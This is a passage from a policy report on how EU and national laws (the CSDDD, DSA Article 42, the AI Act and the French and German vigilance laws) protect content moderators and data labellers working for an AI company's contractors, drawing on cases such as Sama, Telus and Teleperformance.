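Pellworth's influence depends on how much of the contractor's business it provides. A contractor that gets 70% of its work from Pellworth will probably accept new terms, but one that gets 5% may ignore them unless other customers make the same demand. Several AI companies could set a common standard. The Data Labelers Association has been drafting a code of conduct for employers, and WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the labelling firm CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts and better pay.

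A company's strongest threat is to end the business relationship, but doing so can hurt the people it is meant to help. Omnibus I removed the duty to end a relationship as a last resort, so the most Pellworth may now have to do is suspend it. It does not have to suspend the relationship if this would clearly cause worse harm than staying. There is a serious possibility that it would, because the 900 people affected have few other jobs to go to.

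This rule concerns a company that pulls back because of harm and does much less about one that leaves for commercial reasons, as the redundancies at Sama illustrate. Telus similarly cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. A minority union is suing both companies and calls the cuts retaliation for legal action that more than half the workers had begun over alleged pay discrimination (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package, and no court has decided the claim.

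Companies can also move the work to another country. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and that conditions there are even worse. A Kenyan judgment can't easily improve them. The CSDDD would still apply after such a move, though a company could relocate the work before the supervisory authority acts.

### Staffing figures under the DSA

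Article 42 of the DSA comes closest to a rule on moderators. Every six months, very large platforms must publish how many people moderate content for their EU service, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive.

The moderator numbers that platforms publish under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act help readers compare companies. When the Commission looked at the early reports in November 2023, X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, compared with 6,125 at TikTok and 16,974 at YouTube. But Article 42 does not require platforms to publish moderators' pay, sick leave, employer or location. The figures would also leave out someone in Nairobi who reviews Swahili posts for African users.

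The staffing rule also applies only to platforms. Pellworth's chatbot counts as a search engine, so the company would not have to publish its number of moderators. Under the DSA's general transparency rules, it would still have to report the training and assistance it gives them. A sentence such as "All moderators have access to wellness support" might satisfy those rules while revealing almost nothing.

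The DSA is written this way because it protects users. A shortage of German-speaking moderators can leave threats online in Germany, so the public has a reason to know about it. Harm to moderators, such as nightmares, matters under the DSA mainly if it leads to worse moderation decisions.

### Labels as data under the AI Act

The AI Act treats labelling as a question of data quality. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage labelling properly, among other steps, because bad labels can make a hiring tool biased. Pellworth must document where the training data for its general-purpose model came from and how it selected and cleaned the data.

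Pellworth could do all this without mentioning the labellers' wages. If two contractors produced equally accurate labels, one paying a living wage and the other using unpaid overtime, the AI Act would not distinguish between them. Workers get some indirect protection because tired people make mistakes, and a careful developer may slow the pace to improve its data. But this gives Pellworth no reason to help a contractor whose exhausted staff are still accurate.

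### What French and German law have achieved

France's duty of vigilance law has probably contributed to one improvement. In July 2019 the campaign group Sherpa and the union federation UNI Global Union sent a formal notice under the law to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company with call centres and moderators around the world. They complained about working conditions and interference with unions in several countries. In December 2022 Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI on the right to organise and on health and safety, including for moderators.

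The company also faced pressures besides the law. A month before the agreement, Colombia had announced an investigation into its treatment of TikTok moderators, and the company's share price had fallen sharply. No French court appears to have ruled on moderation or labelling under the law, but the notice made the parent company in Paris answerable for offices thousands of kilometres away.

Germany's law has achieved less for these workers. As originally passed, it covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, so it could apply to a German carmaker that buys labelled street scenes but not to Pellworth, which has no branch there. It also requires companies to do less about indirect suppliers, where some of the worst-paid labelling takes place. No published decision under the law seems to concern data work.

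The French example matters for Nairobi because in 2023 Teleperformance bought Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama as Meta's moderator there. Teleperformance is also large enough for the CSDDD to apply to it directly, so from July 2029 it will have to look for harm to moderators at its own subsidiaries, whatever its customers do. Sama is too small for the CSDDD to apply to it directly, so its workers will depend on due diligence by customers such as Pellworth.
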